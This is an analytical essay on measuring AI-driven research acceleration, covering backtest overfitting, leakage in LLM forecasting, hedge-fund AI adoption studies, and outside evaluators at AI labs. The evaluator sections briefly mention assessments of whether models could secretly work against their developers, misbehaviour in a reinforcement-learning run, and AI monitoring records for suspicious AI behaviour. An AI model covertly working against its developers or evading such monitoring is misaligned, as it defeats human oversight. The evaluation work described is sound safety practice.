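The more signals an agent tests, the better the luckiest one will look, even if none is any good. A signal's measured Sharpe ratio over T years has a standard error of about 1/√T, or 0.32 for a ten-year backtest. The table assumes that the signals are independent and that each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero.

| Worthless signals tested | Expected Sharpe ratio of the best one |
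|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 |

A Sharpe ratio of 1 would be promising if a fund had tested only one idea, but meaningless if an agent had tried 1,000 and reported only the best.

The fund can require a higher Sharpe ratio, but it would need to set the threshold at about 1.23 to keep the chance that any of 1,000 worthless signals passes by luck at 5%. A genuine signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would then pass only about 1% of the time, compared with nearly half the time if the fund had tested it alone at the usual 5% level. So ten times as many ideas won't produce ten times as many discoveries unless the agent's ideas are good.

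Keeping some data back for a final test helps only until the agent uses the result to revise a signal, because the reserved data then become part of the search. A fund can always test on new prices, but it has to wait a year for each year of data.

### Models that have read about the future

Language models can also make backtests misleading, because their training data may cover events after the date being tested. If a researcher asks a model trained on text from 2024 to judge a company's prospects from a call with investors in January 2023, its answer may draw on reports that the shares later doubled. The backtest will look excellent, but the results will not carry over to live trading.

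The surest remedy is to test a model only on events after its training data ends. This leaves the newest models with the shortest usable history, and a fund will want to replace a model by the time it has a decent record. After one year, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is 1, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 would typically be only one standard error above zero.

Researchers at AIA Labs, the part of the hedge fund Bridgewater that is trying to build an "artificial investor" (Bridgewater, *AIA Labs*), ran into this problem when they tested a forecasting system. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. Several agents search the news independently, and each estimates the probability of an event. A supervising agent looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. Because language models tend to give probabilities too close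 to 50%, a final correction moves the result further away from it.

Alur and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 498 questions from a public benchmark, the system scored 0.108 and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.111. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

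The comparison with market prices matters more to a fund, because a forecast makes money only if the price doesn't already reflect it. Alur and colleagues tested the system on 322 prediction markets, asking about each on five dates. The system scored 0.126, worse than the market price at 0.111. But a mixture of two thirds market price and one third system forecast scored 0.106, about 4% better than the price alone, so the forecasts contained some information that the price lacked. It is less clear whether a fund could profit from that information, because the scores ignore trading costs and prices in large financial markets are probably harder to improve on.

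The questions postdated the model's training data, but its web searches could still reveal the answers. For example, a search for an analysis of Google's share price might return an article that someone had updated after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues used a language model to flag such leaks, then checked 502 search records by hand and found that it had caught 16 leaks and missed 9. Removing everything the language model flagged hardly changed the system's score, but this test didn't remove the leaks it had missed.

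A test on open markets is more convincing, because the outcomes could not have leaked to the system. On 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, but that is too few questions to show which forecasts better. This is good evidence that an AI system could forecast about as well as experts by late 2025. It doesn't show how much time the system saves Bridgewater's researchers.

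### Funds that trade as if they had read ChatGPT's answers

The best-known evidence on returns comes from Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, which the Ivy College of Business lists as published in the *Review of Financial Studies*. Funds rarely reveal how they use AI, so the researchers inferred it from trades. Large US investors must report their shareholdings every quarter. For 644 hedge fund companies between 2016 and 2024, Sheng and colleagues tried to explain the changes in these holdings with five ordinary financial variables. Then they added ChatGPT's answers to 14 questions about each company, based on its calls with investors, and calculated

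$$\text{reliance} = R^2_{\text{with ChatGPT}} - R^2_{\text{without}}$$

where R² is the share of the variation in trades that the variables explain. By a stricter statistical test, the share of funds using generative AI rose from about 21% in 2022 to nearly 60% in 2024.

Funds that relied heavily on generative AI began to outperform the rest once the model behind ChatGPT became available. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of reliance was associated with an extra 0.45 to 0.87 percentage points of alpha a quarter, or 1.8% to 3.5% a year. Sheng and colleagues gave this annual range in a May 2025 version of their paper and later rounded it to 2% to 4%. Sheng's abstract for another version, *Generative AI and Asset Management*, gives 3% to 5%. Other asset managers, such as mutual funds, showed no clear benefit.

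The measure has serious weaknesses. Goyal (2025), in a discussion also titled *Generative AI and Asset Management*, points out that R² rises whenever one adds variables, even useless ones, so every fund appears to rely on ChatGPT a little. The size of this effect is easy to work out. If ChatGPT's answers had nothing to do with a fund's trades in n stocks, adding 14 of them would still raise R² by about

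$$(1-R^2_{\text{without}})\,\frac{14}{n-6}$$

on average. With R² at 0.1 to start with, a fund that traded 60 stocks would get a reliance of 0.23 by chance, and one that traded 300 would get 0.04. The average in the study is 0.26. A high score may therefore often mean only that a fund holds few stocks, and a change in how such funds performed after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. Sheng and colleagues partly answer this with a further test, in which early adopters also had to pass the stricter statistical test. The results were similar.

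Goyal also notes that the measure ignores direction, so a fund that sold whenever ChatGPT was optimistic would count as relying on it. Sheng and colleagues later reported that trades that followed the AI signal returned 2.57% a quarter, while those that went against it returned 0.35%. But they inferred whether the signal meant buy or sell from each fund's own trading pattern, so a fund that consistently did the opposite of ChatGPT would still seem to follow it.

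The researchers also surveyed 45 hedge funds, 33 of them from their sample. By the end of 2022, seven of the 33 (21%) had adopted generative AI, the same share as under their measure. The match is encouraging, but seven funds is a small number. Evidence from ChatGPT outages is weaker. On two of the four measures of return, the advantage shrank in quarters with many outages, but about 80% of the surveyed funds said that outages made no noticeable difference to them.

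Even if the measure identifies users of AI, the extra returns may have another cause. The period after the model's release covers only nine quarters, during which shares in AI companies rose sharply. Managers who tried ChatGPT early may also have been keener to buy those shares, and standard adjustments for risk might not remove the effect. Sheng and colleagues also calculated returns from reported shareholdings, which leave out short positions, trades within the quarter and fees, so investors in these funds may have earned quite different returns.

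### How the first AI funds lost their lead

Funds built on older machine learning have a longer record. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) identified them from descriptions of their strategies. According to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), these funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017. The researchers found no clear advantage after that, even for the funds that had adopted AI first.

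AI-driven funds also beat other funds run by the same company, by about 0.35 percentage points a month. This suggests that AI strategies contributed to the returns, because good management should have helped both kinds of fund. The later decline is therefore more worrying for funds that now hope to profit from agents.

The obvious explanation is that more funds found the same signals and competed the profits away, which should make their returns move together. The average correlation between two AI-driven funds was only 0.02, compared with 0.12 for other funds, which counts against simple crowding. However, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, found that AI funds moved together more than others. Because the result reversed within a year, it is weak evidence either way.

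These findings are compatible with those of Sheng and colleagues. The older AI funds mostly trade liquid instruments using broad economic strategies, while Sheng and colleagues' study covers any hedge fund that picks stocks as if it had read ChatGPT's answers. Both studies are consistent with a new tool giving funds an advantage while few of them have it.

### Why one fund's returns can't settle it

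Suppose that agents improve a fund's research so much that its true Sharpe ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.3. If the fund's volatility is 10% a year, this adds 3 percentage points to its yearly return, about as much as the adoption study found. To detect the change, an investor compares T years of returns before it with T years after. Each measured ratio has a standard error of 1/√T, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(2/T). For the improvement of 0.3 to be two standard errors,

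$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}} = 0.3, \quad\text{so}\quad T = \frac{8}{0.3^2} \approx 89$$

The investor would need 89 years of returns before the change and 89 years after it.

*Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* (Basak, 2024) reports that the fund started in July 2024 and would include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. According to Institutional Investor, the company's AIA Labs 15 strategy returned 11% in 2025 and its flagship, Pure Alpha 18, returned 34%. If the numbers in the names are target volatilities, the returns were about 0.7 and 1.9 times volatility. For two independent strategies, the gap of 1.2 has a standard error of 1.4 over one year, so one year of returns is too little to show that people still invest better than AI.

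Studying many funds at once helps only to a limited extent, because their returns tend to rise and fall together. With 100 funds and an average correlation of 0.12, the investor would still need about 12 years on each side. Comparing adopters with other funds over the same months, as Sheng and colleagues did, removes much of this shared movement, but it doesn't remove the effects of other things the adopters have in common, such as a tendency to hold AI shares.

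The problem is also smaller for firms with very high Sharpe ratios, which some achieve by making huge numbers of small trades. If such a firm's ratio rose from 5 to 6.5, also a gain of 30%, four years on each side would be enough.

A fund could find out much faster from its own records, by trading 200 signals proposed by agents and 200 proposed by people, all in small amounts, for a year. If the signals were independent, the difference between the two groups' average Sharpe ratios would have a standard error of about 0.1, so an advantage of 0.3 would be easy to detect. Real signals overlap, so the fund would need more of them or more time, but probably not decades. A fund that liked the result would have little reason to publish it.

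### If every fund gets faster

Even perfect data on funds' returns might not show whether AI has sped up their research, because competing funds could all work faster without earning more. Suppose five funds evenly split $100 million a year from the slow reaction of share prices to company news, and AI agents then let all five find each opportunity in half the time. Each fund still earns about $20 million at most. If the competition makes prices react faster, they all earn less, although any fund without agents would have earned even less.

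Griffin expects something similar across business. He told his audience in June that the moats protecting companies from competitors were "being filled in at lightning speed", and that small teams with agents would be able to challenge large firms.

Sheng and colleagues found signs that prices have adjusted. After ChatGPT's release, shares owned more heavily by high-reliance funds had stronger immediate reactions to earnings news and drifted less over the following months. In 2022, dealers also set a wider gap between buying and selling prices for shares that these funds traded heavily, especially on days with earnings news. Dealers usually do this when they fear some customers know more than they do. By 2024, when most hedge funds used generative AI, the extra gap on those days had disappeared.

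## What outsiders can check

How much an outsider can check depends first on what a company sells. AI laboratories release models, chip companies sell chips, and quantitative funds give their investors little more than returns.

### What leaves the building

Anyone who pays for access can test a released model. The tests show what the model can do, but not how many people, chips and AI agents it took to make. The newest models also stay inside the laboratory, and the faster pace at Anthropic is much clearer when those models are included.

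Chips are easier to examine. A customer can measure a chip's speed and power use, and a specialist firm can open the package and measure the circuits under a microscope. But nobody can tell from the chip whether it took nine months or 18 to design, or which circuits AI proposed.

Funds reveal the least. Their quarterly reports list shareholdings but not the research behind a trade, and their returns are usually too noisy to show an improvement quickly.

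Outsiders can judge a chip quite well, a released AI model fairly well and a trading signal hardly at all, but they can't tell from any of these products how fast the research went. Even full access to a company's records wouldn't settle whether AI sped up the research, because how long the work would have taken without AI would still be an estimate.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

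Claims of fast research can attract investors and staff, and they matter most to a company about to sell shares. Investors may pay more if they think compounding progress will make today's leader hard to catch. Funds raising money and software companies selling AI tools to chip designers have a similar reason to talk about AI.

Safety thresholds give companies a reason to understate how much of their research is automated. Anthropic's policy calls for expensive precautions once the company says it has met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company plans to record all critical AI-development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could also understate automation for fear of government intervention. A laboratory that has found a faster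 way to work also has a reason to keep that from its rivals.

Anthropic had both kinds of incentive in autumn 2026. In its public risk report in August, it put the speed-up below the threshold. In its prospectus in November, shortly before a share sale, it said it had met the threshold. Both statements could be honest, because the second relied on expected progress. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's position changed because of new evidence or because its incentives changed.

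The same statement about AI speeding up research can attract investors and alarm regulators, so the usual remedy of giving more weight to statements that go against a company's interest doesn't help much here.

Thresholds also reduce a rate to a yes or no. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds for AI research as not reached, according to FutureSearch. If a threshold is 2x, "not reached" could mean anything from no acceleration to 1.9x. The companies don't share a definition either. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement compares a model's effect to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, which describes how much the model helps researchers rather than how fast research progresses.

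Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress. The policy compares that pace with past progress, as Cotra describes, and with the progress Anthropic would expect now without much help from AI. Only Anthropic has the data to make the second comparison.

### Repeating a published result

The most convincing check is to repeat the work, as the San Diego group tried to do with AlphaChip. This can show whether a method or design is as good as its makers claim. Checking a kernel can take minutes, since anyone with the code and the right chip can time it against the best alternative.

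However, outsiders learn little about research speed by repeating the result. They can confirm that a kernel runs 1.5 times as fast, but not that an agent wrote it in an afternoon or that engineers would have needed three weeks. Companies also choose what to publish. If agents tried to improve 200 kernels and succeeded with five, a company could publish only those five, and outsiders could confirm them all without knowing about the other 195.

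Outsiders could check more if laboratories kept better records. Cursor, which makes the code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial, has proposed a standard for labelling AI-written code. If laboratories adopted the same standard, their figures for AI's share of code would at least measure the same thing.

### Standard metrics

Chan and colleagues rate each of their 14 proposed metrics by how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive the results would be. The table gives their ratings for six of the metrics and the main reason each could mislead.

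| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of uplift | High | Low | People misjudge their own speed |
| Computing needed for a fixed level of performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Efficiency can rise without AI's help |
| How researchers spend their hours | Moderate | Low to moderate | A company's priorities can change |
| Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Bigger training runs also raise it |
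| How computing is divided among uses | Moderate to high | High | Demand from customers affects it |
| AI's part in major decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff may play down AI's role |

The second metric is the closest to research acceleration, and Chan and colleagues think leading companies might publish it to advertise their research. But Anthropic, one of the leaders, redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's report, so either the rating is too low or Anthropic was more cautious than it needed to be.

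The metrics are more useful in combination. Suppose a laboratory spends $6 billion a year on computing for research and $4 billion on staff and everything else, so computing is 60% of the total. That share rises to 75% if AI replaces half of the other spending, but also if the laboratory doubles its spending on computing for a bigger training run and AI replaces nobody. A breakdown of how the laboratory uses its computing would distinguish the two cases, because only the second involves much more computing for training.

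Even good metrics could miss a sudden acceleration. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last human bottleneck might speed up research dramatically but change the metrics only slightly. By Amdahl's law, a project could run 10 times as fast if AI did 90% of the work instantly and 20 times as fast if it did 95%, so a five-point rise in AI's share of the work would double the speed.

Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, so someone else would have to verify them. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to survey staff using a standard method. This would be cheap and would make the answers comparable between laboratories, but people would still tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

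### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Outsiders have begun checking at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public but can't reveal what they cover.

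McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from the review behind METR's heavily redacted November report. The new terms might have produced a more informative report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged information and details of model architecture as the categories Anthropic may redact. An estimate of how fast the company's algorithms are improving doesn't obviously fall into any of these, but the list may not be complete. METR's next report on the pace of research should show how narrow the categories are.

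Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. Reuters describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will also pay the consulting company Accenture for evaluations, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR's *Updates* reports that METR takes no payment from the laboratories and raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August.

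Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says large banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of practice. A more important difference seems to be that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

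OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to judge OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models used only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo's start date was still unknown when The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* covered the announcement.

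None of these assignments involves measuring the speed of OpenAI's research. thezvi also thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors have only short pilots, no access to Slack and permission to speak only to certain staff. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

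Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This would seriously hinder any study of acceleration. Interviews were an important part of METR's evidence for how much AI contributed at Anthropic, and what researchers say about that can rarely be proved independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

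Evaluators also need time. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site, over three visits. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of misalignment risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. A similar study of research speed would let METR compare the four companies using a single method.

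Evaluators with enough access could also arrange for a laboratory to give each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others. Comparing what the teams achieve would show how much the new model helps compared with the previous one, and nobody would have to work without AI. The experiment wouldn't measure the total effect of AI, but it would provide much better evidence than polling staff on Slack.

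### Audits, prospectuses and staff who speak out

An auditor checks whether a company's figures follow from its records and its stated method. Anthropic's automation index would be easy to audit. If people re-rated 400 randomly chosen tasks and the true share that Claude leads were 26%, their estimate would be within about 4 points of it 95% of the time. That would be enough to catch a large bias in Claude's ratings. But the audit would not show how much faster research is going, because the index measures only the share of the work that Claude leads.

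A prospectus deserves more trust than a blog post because a company takes a greater legal risk by making false statements in it. In the United States, people who buy the shares can sue over a material falsehood or omission, and the company can be liable even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone. Listed companies get some statutory protection for their forecasts, but it doesn't cover forecasts made in a first public sale of shares.

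Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's filing. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. In the 10 November version, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it.

The second version is the most informative because it is a claim about the past that a court could compare with internal records. Warnings in a prospectus are usually weak evidence, since companies list every risk they can think of to avoid later accusations of hiding one. The claim about the threshold is harder to test because it relies on forecasts. The filing doesn't say which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

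Regulators can also penalize funds that exaggerate. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Such cases may discourage invented claims, but a fund that says its researchers work faster with AI runs little risk, because that claim is hard to disprove.

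Employees may know when a public claim doesn't match the internal evidence, and they can point investigators to a particular document. But they can't tell any better than their employer how fast research would have gone without AI. Speaking out is risky. thezvi reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately. Whether or not the firings were justified, other staff may now be more careful about what they tell assessors.

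### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is the most relevant US law in force. Chan and colleagues quote its requirement that large developers describe how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". Developers must also send regular summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the public can't see the summaries. The law defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and damage, so a company that doubled its research pace without finding a greater risk of catastrophe would not have to report the change.

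SB 53 could still expose acceleration indirectly. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their own safety frameworks. If a framework contains a threshold for research speed, as Anthropic's does, a false statement about that threshold could be illegal. This would not apply to a company that never sets one. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, but mainly those whose job is to deal with serious safety incidents. An engineer who merely thinks the company is understating its research speed might not qualify.

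New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a serious incident. It wouldn't show whether AI is speeding up research either.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks the companies that sign it to consider whether a model could automate AI research, and to report their risk assessments to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act also requires some disclosure of training compute. With those figures, the AI Office could check whether a jump in capability came from a bigger training run, which is one of the main alternatives to the explanation that AI sped up the research. But these rules mostly apply to models on the European market, so a laboratory could use an internal model for research for months before the rules covered it. Most of what the AI Office receives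 is also confidential.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The companies that signed it agreed to external auditors, and OpenAI says its four new assessments support that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI describes the commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls. An auditor could approve those controls without checking how fast the research is going.

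Investigators may learn more than these rules would reveal. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general accusing the company of putting "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety. Courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, and records of how quickly OpenAI develops its models could be relevant to that accusation. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an inquiry into the whole industry.

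### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic's main argument for secrecy is that details of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. Outside evaluators also give secrets another place to leak from, and an organisation that holds the secrets of several laboratories is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

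Funds have an even stronger commercial reason for secrecy, and the public loses less by not knowing how fast their research is going.

The public interest is much greater for AI laboratories. Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at the think tank RAND, told Marketplace that now is the time to prepare for AI that improves itself. RAND has published a study of the subject, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. Governments will find it hard to prepare if they don't know whether research is going 1.2 or 2 times as fast as it otherwise would. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. If METR has misread Anthropic's data, the outside experts most likely to notice can't see the evidence.

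As a compromise, Chan and colleagues propose that companies report the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. But there are so few frontier laboratories that even an average reveals a lot. If the published average for three laboratories showed a 4-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a laboratory with a 3-fold gain could work out that the other two averaged 4.5-fold, which would tell it that it was behind but not how to catch up.

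Laboratories can also publish a revealing number without explaining how they achieved it. OpenAI did this with its perplexity series and, according to thezvi, called on other companies to do the same.
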